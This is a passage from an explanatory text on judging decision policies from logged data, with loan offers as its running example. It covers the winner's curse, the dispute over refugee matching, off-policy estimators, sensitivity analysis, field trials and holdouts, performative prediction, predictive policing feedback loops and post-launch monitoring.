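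Many of the 53 papers gave no justification. Twenty-five cited the model's accuracy and 19 the stability of its results. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation. Only five papers used machine learning, so the practice isn't limited to complicated models. The sample covers only one journal, and only papers that report an improvement in the abstract, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

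Two constructed examples show why accuracy and stability aren't enough. In the first, put in terms of the loan process, a bank can set a discount anywhere between 0 and 1 percentage point, and the log contains discounts set at random. The true gain rises in a straight line from 0 without a discount to 10 at a discount of 0.99, then falls in a straight line to 0 at a discount of 1. An analyst fits a straight line that starts at zero. If the peak has height h and lies at discount d, the best-fitting slope with unlimited data is

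slope = (1 + d) × h / 2 = (1 + 0.99) × 10 / 2 = 9.95

The line explains about 96% of the variation in the logged gains. It predicts the highest gain, 9.95, at the full discount, so the bank chooses that discount and gains nothing. Retraining on a second sample doesn't help, because it gives the same line. The bank could have found the problem in the logs, where customers with discounts above 0.995 brought in only 2.5 on average.

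The researchers accept that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but they used one because their example has only one variable. Real models use many features, so there are many rare combinations where a model can be badly wrong without losing much overall accuracy. An optimiser will favour the combinations where the model predicts too high a value.

In the first example the model has the wrong shape. The second example uses a model that could represent the truth exactly. Nearly every customer in the log got an offer, and profit depends only on financial strength, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

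profit = 10 × strength

The analyst's model has one term for the offer, one for strength and one for strength multiplied by the offer. The last two are almost identical in the log, because the offer equals 1 for nearly everyone. The analyst can therefore tell from the log that their two coefficients add up to 10, but can hardly tell how to divide the 10 between them. Ridge regression, a standard form of regularisation, penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, so it picks 5 and 5, which has a penalty of 50, over 10 and 0, which has a penalty of 100.

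The model correctly predicts 10 × strength for customers with an offer, but it predicts 5 × strength for customers without one. For a customer with a strength of −1, it therefore predicts that withholding the offer reduces the bank's loss from 10 to 5, although the true loss is 10 either way. The resulting policy withholds offers from everyone of below-average strength. Model-based evaluation estimates an improvement of about 2 per customer, but the true improvement is zero.

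Splitting the sample usually protects against chance errors, because a second model trained on other customers makes different errors. Here the second model makes the same error, because the new sample also contains almost nobody without an offer and the penalty again divides the 10 equally. The paper proves that the false gain can persist even as the prediction error shrinks to zero. But in the proof, customers without an offer become rarer as the log grows. If their share stayed fixed, a large enough log would remove the bias, so the result is more a warning about rare actions than about large logs.

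### The dispute over refugee matching

The same researchers then tested model-based evaluation on a realistic problem. American resettlement agencies decide where new refugees will live and record who has a job after 90 days. In 2018, Kirk Bansak and others proposed assigning refugees to places by predicted employment, and reported large gains, as estimated by model-based evaluation. Agencies in several countries have since used such methods to place thousands of refugees.

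The researchers simulated refugees and 43 locations with characteristics like those in the 2018 study, but made each person's chance of a job

chance = ½ × personal effect + ½ × location effect

Under this formula, no assignment can raise total employment if every place is full. Suppose two refugees have personal effects of 0.6 and 0.2, and two locations have effects of 0.4 and 0.1. The refugees' chances of employment add up to 0.65 under either assignment. Any improvement an evaluation reports must therefore be false.

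The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, assigned another 1,000 by predicted employment, and repeated the assignment 250 times. With boosted trees, the method of the 2018 study, model-based evaluation produced estimated improvements of around 60%. Two other kinds of model had smaller biases, but the researchers warn against preferring them because their ranking by bias changed under other settings. Retraining the models on resampled data, as another refugee study had done, left much of the bias for boosted trees and all of it for one of the other models. Weighting gave correct estimates on average, but they varied too much from run to run to be useful.

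The simulation shows that this evaluation can produce a large estimated gain when there is no real gain. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show the gain in the real data was false. They sent their criticism to the developers of the matching method before publishing it, and the developers responded with new estimates.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, applied weighting and doubly robust estimation to records from the agency Global Refuge. They estimated gains for the original 2018 assignments and for new ones based on a different model and all of the agency's assignments in 2016. They used ten set-ups in all, varying other choices such as whether to avoid the largest weights by treating locations that received under 1% of refugees as a single place. The table shows one set-up for each set of assignments,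 with gains in percentage points of employment.

| Estimator | Original assignments, gain | 95% range | New assignments, gain | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | none given | 8.4 | none given |
| Weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 | 4.3 | −7.0 to 15.7 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 | 8.5 | 0.0 to 17.0 |
| Doubly robust, local version | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 | 8.6 | 2.4 to 14.8 |

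Employment under the agency's own assignments was about 34% in both periods. The local version replaces the overall chance of being sent to each location with the share of refugees recommended for that location whom the agency actually sent there.

Every estimate in all ten set-ups was positive, and the model-based gain was often lower than the others. Bansak and colleagues conclude that the 2018 results were not a product of the winner's curse. These results are evidence against a bias as extreme as the one in the simulation, where the whole gain was false. But the ranges are wide, and the weighted range included zero in four of the ten set-ups. The weighted gain varied from 1.6 to 20.7 points. In the original assignments, the doubly robust range is compatible with a true gain of half the model-based figure, or with no gain. The ten set-ups also reuse many of the same refugees, so their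 positive results are much weaker evidence than positive results from ten separate studies would be.

The ranges may be too narrow as well. They reflect only the randomness in how the agency placed these particular refugees, and leave out variation from one year's arrivals to the next. The published variance formula also treats each refugee as if the agency had placed them separately, although families move together.

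The two groups disagree about what regularisation does. In the ridge example it creates a false difference between actions, which the optimiser then exploits. Bansak and colleagues suggest that in their models it instead pulled predictions for different locations together, which understated the benefit of a good match. Both can happen, and which one has happened can't be inferred from a model's accuracy. On the present evidence, matching probably raised employment in these records, but nobody can say with confidence whether by 3 points or by 15.

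### A loan process with known answers

De Moor and colleagues used SimBank, their artificial loan process with known outcomes, to check RealCause. RealCause is a neural network that learns from a log and then generates outcomes for actions nobody took. It is the most common evaluator in prescriptive process monitoring, and they cite five studies that rely on it.

In the test, the simulated bank must decide when to contact its headquarters about an application. Early contact saves time, but costs more while the bank is unsure of the client's quality. De Moor and colleagues measured gain as the change in total profit compared with the bank's usual policy, so a gain of 0.2 means 20% more profit. They trained RealCause once on a log in which the bank had acted at random, and once on a log in which 99.9% of cases followed the usual policy. The table gives average gains over five runs, with standard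 deviations in brackets.

| Policy | Random log, true gain | Random log, RealCause | Confounded log, true gain | Confounded log, RealCause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random timing | −0.235 (0.016) | −0.230 (0.033) | −0.235 (0.016) | 0.091 (0.640) |
| Standard effect model | 0.691 (0.072) | 0.619 (0.075) | 0.053 (0.375) | −0.008 (0.858) |
| Effect model trained with RealCause | 0.565 (0.001) | 0.457 (0.101) | 0.198 (0.454) | 2.249 (4.551) |
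| Deep Q-learning | 0.766 (0.013) | 0.675 (0.064) | not tested | not tested |
| Q-learning on grouped cases | 0.661 (0.037) | 0.584 (0.055) | not tested | not tested |

The last two policies learn by reinforcement learning in the simulator, so confounding in a log doesn't affect them.

On the random log, RealCause ranked all five policies correctly and understated the gains of the four trained ones by 0.07 to 0.11. On the confounded log, it estimated one policy's gain at 2.249, when the true gain was 0.198. This policy had learned from outcomes that RealCause generated, so the policy and its evaluation had the same errors. RealCause also ranked random timing above the standard effect model, although random timing loses 23.5% of profit and the effect model gains about 5%.

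Neither result shows a consistent bias, because there were only five runs and the standard deviations are large. The average of 2.249 has a standard deviation of 4.551, and so a standard error of about 2, and the gap between 0.091 and −0.008 could easily be due to chance. The problem is that the estimates vary so much between runs that a bank could not rely on a single evaluation of a policy.

The simulated bank bases its policy on features that the log records, so RealCause's difficulty here is mainly a lack of overlap. RealCause learned from 10,000 cases, of which only about ten departed from the bank's usual policy. De Moor and colleagues found that the standard effect model, trained on 100,000 cases, performed about the same until more than 95% of the log followed the bank's policy. A modest share of random decisions can therefore make a log much more useful.

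De Moor, Weytjens and De Smedt (2025) tried to build a better evaluator in *ProCause*. RealCause uses a single network design, with shared layers followed by a separate branch for each action. ProCause adds two more designs, a single model that takes the action as an input and a set of separate models, one for each action. It can average the three. It can also use networks that read the events of a case in order.

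They tested the versions in SimBank on two decisions, what interest rate to set and when to contact headquarters, with 75% to 99.9% of the log following the bank's policy. For seven policies, they compared the evaluator's outcomes with the true ones, using 1,000 test cases and 50 simulated outcomes for each. The average of the three designs was the most consistent choice. Networks that read events in order did slightly better on the timing decision, and simpler networks were steadier on the interest rate.

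An evaluator could predict outcomes well and still rank the policies badly, or predict outcomes badly and rank the policies well. More confounding generally made the outcome predictions less accurate but had no consistent effect on the rankings. A ranking can stay correct despite confounding because an error that is the same for every policy doesn't change their order, as with confounded effect scores. For the timing decision, even the rankings agreed only weakly with the true ones, and most interventions in this field involve timing.

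The researchers also checked ProCause on the two real loan logs, BPIC2012 and BPIC2017. In every statistical test, at least one version generated actions or outcomes that the test could not distinguish from the recorded ones. This is a weak check on an evaluator, because two evaluators can reproduce the recorded outcomes equally well and still disagree completely about the outcomes missing from the logs.

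### Published gains in process monitoring

Shoush and Dumas report totals for the loan process that assume the effect scores are accurate. This kind of model-based evaluation is the most vulnerable to errors in those scores. A method that is better at finding customers whose effects are overestimated would get a higher total.

One can check whether such a total is plausible by calculating the effect it implies. In their 2021 paper, treating 25% of cases gave a total gain of 10,000. If the test set was a fifth of the log, as in the 2022 paper, that is about 1,570 offers with a gain of 6.4 each. The average effect score must be (6.4 + 1) / 20 = 0.37, so a second offer would prevent the loss of more than one customer in three. The randomised trials described earlier found effects of only about 0.06 for student-aid reminders and 0.02 for a telephone company's calls. A second loan offer is a stronger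 intervention than a text message, but an effect of 0.37 would need direct evidence.

Weighting the logs could provide some evidence of a policy's gain, although the timing of offers makes this difficult. If staff have a 10% chance of making the second offer at each step of an application, a policy that makes it at the fourth step matches only the customers who received it at that step. The chance of a match is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%, so each match represents about 14 customers. Analysts can get more matches by simplifying the question, for instance by comparing offers in the first two weeks with later offers or no offer.

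All three estimators also fail to account for customers competing for staff time, so the estimated gain may include offers that staff could not have made in time.

### Confounders that the log does not record

Better estimators don't correct for unrecorded confounders. In the first log of keen and lukewarm applicants, staff made offers mostly to keen ones, and 72 of the 100 applicants with an offer accepted. If the log doesn't record keenness, every applicant appears to have had a 50% chance of an offer. The model then predicts that 72% would accept if everyone got an offer. Weighting gives 72 × 2 / 200, which is also 72%. The doubly robust correction is zero, so that estimate is 72% too, while the true figure is 60%.

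Agreement between estimators is therefore not evidence against hidden confounding. This also applies to the refugee estimates, which assume that the agency's placements were unrelated to expected employment after accounting for recorded features. Bansak and colleagues base this assumption on checks of the data and conversations with agency staff.

An analyst who can't measure a hidden confounder can still calculate how strong it would have to be to change the decision. This is called sensitivity analysis. For a hidden trait that a customer either has or lacks, and that changes acceptance by the same amount with and without an offer, the bias is

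bias = difference in how common the trait is × difference the trait makes to acceptance

The first difference is between customers with and without an offer. In the log of keen and lukewarm applicants, 80% of those with an offer were keen, compared with 20% of those without, a difference of 0.60. Keenness raises acceptance by 40 percentage points, so the bias is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, which is the entire apparent effect.

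Suppose that a bank has adjusted for everything in its log and estimates an effect of 0.15, or a gain of 2 per offer. The next table shows the gain that would remain if a hidden trait were more common among customers with an offer.

| How much more common the trait is | Gain if it raises acceptance by 0.20 | Gain if it raises acceptance by 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 1.6 | 1.2 |
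| 30 percentage points | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 50 percentage points | 0.0 | −2.0 |

The gain disappears once the bias reaches 0.10, so the bank has to judge whether a hidden trait is likely to bias the estimate that much. It can remove an important recorded feature, such as income, and see how far the estimate moves. If removing the most influential feature changes the estimate by only 0.02, a hidden trait would need to bias it five times as much to remove the gain. This comparison is reassuring only if the log contains the main things staff respond to. The bank can also ask employees how they choose whom to contact, and have them record for a month how keen each customer seems.

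Hidden confounding can also make an intervention look worse than it is. If staff save second offers for customers who sound ready to leave, those customers will accept less often for reasons unrelated to the offer. Before a bank drops a policy with a low estimated gain, it should consider hidden traits that could bias the estimate in either direction.

For a weighted estimate, the analyst can instead check how much the result would change if the recorded chances were wrong. Suppose 100 customers received an offer, each with a recorded chance of 10%, and 60 accepted. If each customer's true odds of getting an offer could be up to 10% higher or lower, their weights could lie anywhere between about 9.2 and 10.9. Giving the smallest weight to everyone who accepted and the largest to everyone who declined produces an acceptance rate of 56%, and the reverse produces 64%. An error of 10% in the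 odds can therefore move the estimate by nearly the whole break-even effect. If the odds could be wrong by a factor of two, the range would be about 30% to 84%.

These calculations don't measure how much confounding there is. They also don't account for sampling error, so the analyst has to widen the range at each end by the usual margin of error.

### Checking a claimed gain

Suppose a supplier tells the bank that its policy would have gained 6,000 from second offers to 1,000 past applicants. The bank should first work out the effect this claim implies. A gain of 6 per offer requires an average effect of 0.35, so the applicants must have had an average risk of at least 35%.

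Next, the bank should find out how many of the 1,000 received an offer. Suppose 80 did, and the bank lost 50% of them, compared with 54% of the other 920. The measured effect is 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.15. Eighty cases are too few to show whether an offer pays for itself, but the result is hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.35. Before relying on this comparison, the bank should ask how staff chose the 80, and how strong a hidden difference between the two groups would have to be to conceal an effect of 0.35.

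The supplier should also be able to answer these questions:

- Did the model that chose the applicants also calculate the gain? If the supplier used a second model, did it learn from different customers, and does it share the first one's design and penalties?
- How many policies did the supplier try, and did it keep some records aside until it had settled on one?
- How many logged cases match the policy's actions, and how much does the estimate change without the ten that have the largest weights?
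- Is the gain measured against making no offers or against what staff do now? If staff already reach many of the right customers, the second figure will be much smaller.
- Does the stated range cover errors in the effect scores, or only the variation between repeated runs of the same model?

A supplier's claim that its model predicts 90% of outcomes correctly does not show that acting on those predictions will produce a gain. In the discount example, a model that explained 96% of the variation led the bank to choose the only positive discount that produced no gain.

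## Testing the policy in the field and watching it in use

Old records can't show how customers and staff will react to a policy that nobody has tried yet. To find out, the bank has to choose at random which applicants get the policy and compare them with those who don't.

### What to randomise

A field test can randomise who gets an offer, which branches follow the new policy, or whether staff see the scores, and each design measures a different effect.

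| What chance decides | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which applicants get an offer | How much does an offer help each kind of applicant? | Whether staff would carry out a policy based on the answer |
| Which branches follow the new policy | Does the policy do better than current practice? | Which part of the policy made the difference |
| For which applicants staff see a score | Does the score change what staff do, and does that help? | What would happen if staff always followed the score |

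Randomising who gets an offer produces the most reusable data. The student-aid experiment randomised reminders, so its researchers could later estimate how well several ways of choosing students would have worked. But staff in such a trial work through a random list, and they may act differently when the list comes from a model. They may skip customers they consider hopeless, or spend so long on the customers it flags that other applications wait.

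A trial that randomises branches includes these reactions, but it needs more applicants, because applicants at the same branch tend to resemble each other. With 100 applicants per branch and a correlation of only 0.01 between their outcomes, the required number roughly doubles (1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99).

### How many applicants a trial needs

Suppose the bank randomises offers, loses 50% of applicants without one, and wants to detect a fall to 45%. That change of 0.05 is the break-even effect. The usual formula is

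applicants per group = 7.85 × 2 × risk × (1 − risk) / change²

which gives 7.85 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,570. The factor 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. If offers do nothing, the trial should wrongly report an effect, in either direction, only 5% of the time. If they do lower the risk by 0.05, it should detect this 80% of the time.

Detecting an effect is easier than showing that it is profitable. If a trial of this size measures an effect of exactly 0.05, the 95% range runs from about 0.015 to 0.085, and the gain per offer could be anything from −0.7 to 0.7. To show a profit, the bank has to rule out effects of 0.05 or less. About 1,570 applicants per group are again enough if the true effect is 0.10, but the bank needs about 9,800 if it is 0.07.

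The required number of applicants grows even faster if the bank compares everyone under the new policy with everyone under the old one. Suppose the new policy makes offers to a fifth of applicants, the old one made none, and each offer lowers the risk by 0.05. The average risk then falls by only 0.01, so the trial needs 25 times as many applicants, about 39,000 per group. The same dilution weakened the UWV's email trial. The remedy is again to compare only the cases in each group that the new policy would select.

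### A permanent holdout

A successful trial shows that the policy worked for those customers at that time. Later, a competitor may cut its rates, or staff may lose interest in the list. If the bank makes an offer to every selected customer, it will notice if more of them start to leave, but it won't know whether the offers have stopped working.

The bank can keep measuring the offer's effect if it permanently withholds the offer from a random share of the selected applicants, called a holdout. Suppose the policy selects 5,000 applicants a year and the bank holds out 500 of them. It loses 60% of the holdout and 52% of the 4,500 who get an offer. The measured effect is 0.08, so the realised gain is 0.08 × 20 − 1 = 0.6 per offer, or 2,700 a year. The 95% range for the effect is about 0.035 to 0.125, which includes the break-even value of 0.05, so after one year the policy may still be losing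 money. After four years with similar results, the range narrows to about 0.06 to 0.10, which is above break-even. The holdout costs the bank about 300 a year in lost gains.

The holdout also supplies clean training data, because its customers got no offer and their outcomes show the risk that successful offers would otherwise hide. The bank set each selected customer's chance of an offer at 90%, so an analyst who evaluates a later policy by weighting the log doesn't have to guess why staff made some offers and not others.

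A holdout among selected customers does not measure how offers affect the customers the policy does not select. The bank can learn about them by making offers to a random 2% of them, which also keeps some overlap in the log for future policies. Learning this way is slow, because 300 such offers a year are far too few for an effect model.

Withholding help at random is harder to justify when the help is known to work and the harm it prevents is serious. A hospital might then randomise only patients whose scores are close to the threshold, where doctors already disagree about treatment, though the result would apply only to those patients.

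### Winners of real experiments

Companies that run many trials face the winner's curse again when they add up their successes. Suppose the bank tests 100 new versions of its offer letter, none of which makes any difference, and measures each effect with a typical error of 2 percentage points. If it adopts the 50 or so that appear to help and adds up their measured effects, it reports a total improvement of about 80 percentage points.

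Netflix runs thousands of experiments a year, in which random groups of users see different versions of the product. A launch rule then determines which version everyone gets. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compared launch rules by how much each would have added to the company's main long-term measure if applied to 123 past experiments.

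Adding up the winners' measured effects inflated the totals. Running more experiments doesn't remove this bias, which shrinks only when each experiment has more users. The researchers therefore used cross-validation to measure each winner on fresh users. They split each experiment's users into several parts, picked the winner using all parts but one, and measured its effect on the part left out. They repeated this for every part and averaged the results. The method slightly understates the total because each choice relies on fewer users than the actual decision would. Using more parts reduces this bias, though at Netflix the number of parts hardly changed the results.

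Netflix also uses proxies, such as short-term engagement, to decide launches, because long-term retention moves too little to measure in one experiment. Proxies make the inflation worse if their errors are correlated with errors in the main measure. If the group given the new version happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its engagement and retention both look better, even if the new version improved neither. In simulations by Chou and colleagues, the simple total sometimes ranked a poor proxy with this fault above a good one, whereas cross-validation ranked the good one higher.

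At Netflix, the comparison of rules also depended on the method. One rule launched the version that did best on a new proxy if its gain on that proxy was statistically significant. A more permissive rule also accepted a significant gain on the old proxy. By the simple totals, the permissive rule was far ahead, but under cross-validation the two were about equal. The permissive rule scored about 33% above the company's existing rule under cross-validation, and managers adopted it.

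That 33% is uncertain. With p-values of 0.07 to 0.09, a difference this large would appear 7% to 9% of the time if the rules were equally good. The researchers also tried other combinations that they don't report. Cross-validation removes the bias from picking winners within experiments, but picking the rule with the best cross-validated total can inflate that total again.

### When staff see the prediction

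A bank that shows its employees a risk score expects them to spend more time on customers at risk. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, tested a similar expectation in the public employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg. A model predicted how long each newly registered job seeker would stay unemployed, so that caseworkers could give early support to those at risk of long unemployment. After the first meeting, caseworkers recorded their own estimate. The software then showed them the model's prediction for a random half of their cases. The study covers 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014.

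The predictions shifted effort toward the people who needed it least. When the model predicted at most 90 days of unemployment, showing the prediction raised the chance of a second meeting within a month by about 6 percentage points. When it predicted more than 180 days, the chance did not rise. The increase was largest, at about 13 points, when the caseworker had also expected a short spell. When the prediction and the caseworker's own estimate were both between 90 and 180 days, the chance fell by 7 points. Sanctions, training programmes and the number of applications caseworkers required hardly changed.

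Job seekers predicted to have short spells of unemployment also found work sooner. The share who had left unemployment for a job within three months rose by about 7 percentage points. After 12 months the difference was about 5 points and could easily be due to chance, so the extra meetings may mainly have brought forward jobs they would have found anyway. The scheme had some success in increasing early exits, but it failed in its stated purpose of helping people at risk of long unemployment.

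Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers were protecting their reputations. Their offices answer for how quickly people return to work. When someone stays unemployed for eight months, a supervisor usually can't tell whether the case was hard or the caseworker did too little. If the model predicted two months, the caseworker looks at fault, so caseworkers have a reason to put extra effort into cases with favourable predictions. When they saw no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly, which is evidence against the explanation that they simply prefer easy cases.

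The evidence that behaviour changed is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The experiment randomised whether caseworkers saw a prediction, but not whether supervisors did, and a direct test would vary whether supervisors see one. Only one of the four kinds of caseworker behaviour examined showed a clear pattern. Each caseworker also handled cases with and without visible predictions, so extra meetings for some cases may have taken time from others, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

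The prediction explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own estimates, yet it still changed where caseworkers directed their effort. A bank should therefore test how staff use a score before relying on them to correct its mistakes. It should also decide whether managers will see the scores, since an employee who loses a customer with a risk score of 0.10 has more to explain than one who loses a customer with a score of 0.90.

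### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants who seem likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

An adaptation of one of their calculations shows what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model. Suppose that 70% of risky applicants would default at a neutral interest rate, which the bank charges at a score of 0.50, and that higher scores lead to higher rates:

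default rate = 0.70 + 0.2 × (score − 0.50)

The first model gives these applicants a score of 0.70. The bank raises their interest rate, and 74% default. The retrained model gives them a score of 0.74, 74.8% then default, and the default rate eventually settles at 75%. Safe applicants, 30% of whom would default at the neutral interest rate, get lower interest rates, and their default rate settles at 25%.

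Perdomo and colleagues call such an end point performatively stable, because retraining on the data the model has produced gives the same model. The model then looks perfect, because exactly 75% of the applicants with a score of 0.75 default. But the bank's interest rates cause 5 of those 75 percentage points.

A stable model doesn't necessarily have the smallest prediction error. In this example, the average squared error would be lowest if the bank gave risky applicants a score of 0.83 and safe ones 0.17. About 77% of the risky applicants and 23% of the safe ones would then default, so the scores would be too extreme. The average error would still be smaller because extreme interest rates make the outcomes more predictable. A bank that judges its model only by prediction error therefore has a reason to push risky customers further toward default.

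Retraining doesn't always converge. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction. In the loan process, this could happen if second offers worked on everyone. The model predicts that customers will leave, so the bank makes offers and they all stay. The retrained model predicts that they will stay, so the bank stops its offers and they all leave. The paper proves that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is sufficiently well behaved. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that a suitably regularised form of retraining can converge even if the model's influence is strong, provided the data contain what Hardt calls a stable signal.

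Convergence gives the bank only limited reassurance, because a model can stabilise at a bad outcome. A holdout addresses the cause more directly. If a risk model learns only from customers who receive no offer, it keeps predicting that they would leave, however well the offers work. In the interest-rate example, the bank would have to charge a random group of applicants the neutral rate.

### Patrols that follow their own records

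A different feedback loop arises when a policy changes what the organisation records, as when inspectors find fraud only where they look. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two neighbourhoods each day. An urn contains red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for the other, in proportion to recorded crimes. The officer draws a ball, visits the neighbourhood it represents, and puts the ball back. If the officer sees a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

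If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this. The share of visits settles at a random level that depends on the balls the urn starts with. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, the share typically ends about 11 percentage points from an even split. An officer who chose the neighbourhood at random each day would find the correct rates.

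If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second neighbourhood. Relative to the balls it already has, the second neighbourhood gains new ones 10% faster, and this advantage compounds, but very slowly. By a rough calculation that ignores chance, if both start with 10 balls, the first will have about 660 when the second reaches 1,000, and will still get 40% of the visits. For a long time, luck in the early records would matter more than the difference in crime.

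The feedback loop runs faster when old records expire, because each new one then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this using estimated drug crime in two Oakland neighbourhoods, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, the officer was going only to the neighbourhood with more crime, although it should have received 56.7% of the visits.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the record no matter where the officer is, but the researchers stress that these reports don't remove it. Under their formula, though, giving reports half the weight would bring the busier Oakland neighbourhood's share to about 60%, which is close to the correct figure. This assumes that residents everywhere report crimes at the same rate, which the researchers doubt.

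Their remedy discards some of the crimes that the officer discovers from the data. If the officer goes to one of two neighbourhoods 90% of the time, the police discard 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other. This is a version of inverse propensity weighting, and it likewise works only if the officer sometimes visits every neighbourhood.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes of 500 by 500 feet to patrol when they had time. An algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random, drew the boxes, and the officers did not know which.

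The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the comparison days. Arrests in each division as a whole stayed the same or fell slightly. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but its boxes also had many more crimes, so arrests per crime did not rise. In one division, arrests per crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5%.

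These results don't refute the urn model, because the trial's algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car crime, not from the arrests or discoveries on patrol that drive the feedback loop. Switching daily between the algorithm's and the analysts' maps would also hide a slow loop, since the analysts used police records that included crimes recorded on the algorithm's days. Because the trial compared the algorithm with analysts, it can't show whether arrests under either were fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge.

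The benefits of the patrols are uncertain too. At average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that several people who wrote the original 2015 trial report had a financial stake in PredPol, the company behind the software. It adds that a randomised trial of another system, in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

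### Harmful policies that look accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a harmful policy can leave a model's ranking accuracy unchanged or even raise it. Many organisations still take steady accuracy after launch as a sign that nothing is wrong.

One example is radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. To spare people needless side effects, a hospital decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, so the hospital stops treating patients who have them, even though these tumours respond best to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment therefore die sooner, as the model predicted.

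Suppose a hospital used to treat all its patients, 100 with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. With treatment, 50 of the patients with fast-growing tumours and 70 of those with slow-growing ones lived for six months. Without treatment, only 30 of the patients with fast-growing tumours would live that long, but 70 of those with slow-growing ones still would. The next table compares this hospital with a bank that starts making successful offers to its riskier customers.

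| | Bad outcomes before | Bad outcomes after | Ranking accuracy before | Ranking accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stops treating 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 80 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bank makes offers to 100 risky customers | 90 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The hospital's model improves because the policy widens the gap between the two groups. The bank's offers reduce the number of risky customers who leave from 60 to 40 out of 100, while 30 of the other 100 leave either way. This narrows the gap, so the bank's model gets worse. A rule that shut down any policy whose model lost accuracy would stop the bank's offers and let the hospital's policy continue.

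Whether a change in ranking accuracy is good news depends on who got the treatment before. van Amsterdam and colleagues show this for a simple setting with two kinds of patient and an old policy that treated either everyone or no one. If nobody used to get the treatment and the new policy treats people at high risk, a rise in ranking accuracy means harm and a fall means benefit. If everyone used to get it, the reverse is true. Real policies rarely treat everyone or no one, so ranking accuracy alone can't show whether a new policy helps.

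Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, gives more information. After the hospital's change, the model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survive. Investigating this mismatch would reveal the harm. However, a common response is to retrain the model, which would then correctly predict 30% and make treatment look even more futile. The paper also proves that, in this setting, a model with good calibration both before and after launch has changed nobody's outcome, so perfect calibration in use is a reason to check whether the policy has any effect.

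### Gaming

Job training provides an example of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. When agencies judge training staff by how many participants find work, without accounting for how hard each case is, staff have a reason to favour easy cases, a practice called cream-skimming. Arni and Körtner cite Courty and Marschke (2004) and two later studies that documented such responses in these programmes.

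For example, suppose a training centre has 100 places. It can fill them with people who have an 80% chance of finding work with or without training, or with people whose chance rises from 30% to 50% with training. The centre would report 80 successes with the first group and only 50 with the second, even though the training causes none of the successes in the first group and 20 of those in the second.

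A random holdout exposes this kind of gaming, because people in the easy group who get no training find work just as often. But it can miss gaming by customers who wait for a cheaper second offer. Suppose 100 applicants do this. The bank makes an offer to 90, who all sign, and holds out 10, of whom 4 get tired of waiting and go elsewhere. The measured effect is 0.40, so the estimated gain is 7 per offer and 630 in total. Without the policy, all 100 would have signed. The bank has spent 90 on offers and lost 4 customers worth 20 each, so it is 170 worse off before the cost of the discounts.

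The comparison fails because the policy also changed the behaviour of the holdout. To detect this, the bank has to withhold second offers from whole regions and compare all applicants there with all applicants elsewhere. It can also track how long customers take to sign. If that time grows only in regions with the policy, customers have probably learned to wait.

### What to monitor, and when to stop

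The bank should decide before launch what it will measure and what would make it stop, while nobody's reputation depends on the result. For second offers, the list might look like this.

| What to measure | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gain against the holdout | The whole 95% range is below zero | Stop the offers |
| Complaints, refusals to repay and other harms | A harm exceeds its agreed limit | Stop the offers |
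| Offers to holdout customers | Staff make offers to many of them anyway | Pause until the comparison works again |
| Which flagged customers staff contact | Staff skip the hardest or easiest cases | Ask staff why, then change the instructions or incentives |
| Risk scores against losses in the holdout | Losses no longer match the scores | Retrain on customers without an offer |
| Effect of random offers to unselected customers | It is as large as for selected customers | Choose customers differently |
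| Time to sign, by region | It grows only where the policy runs | Compare whole regions |

The limits on complaints and other harms matter because the gain function may omit them. Technology companies use similar limits, which Chou and colleagues call guardrail metrics. The companies allow a launch only if, for example, app crashes or calls to customer service don't increase.

The list of reasons to stop does not include a decline in the model's ranking, because a decline may mean that the offers are working. Comparing scores with customer losses in the holdout is more informative, because those customers got no offer. If the two no longer match, either the model is out of date or customers now behave differently because they expect an offer.

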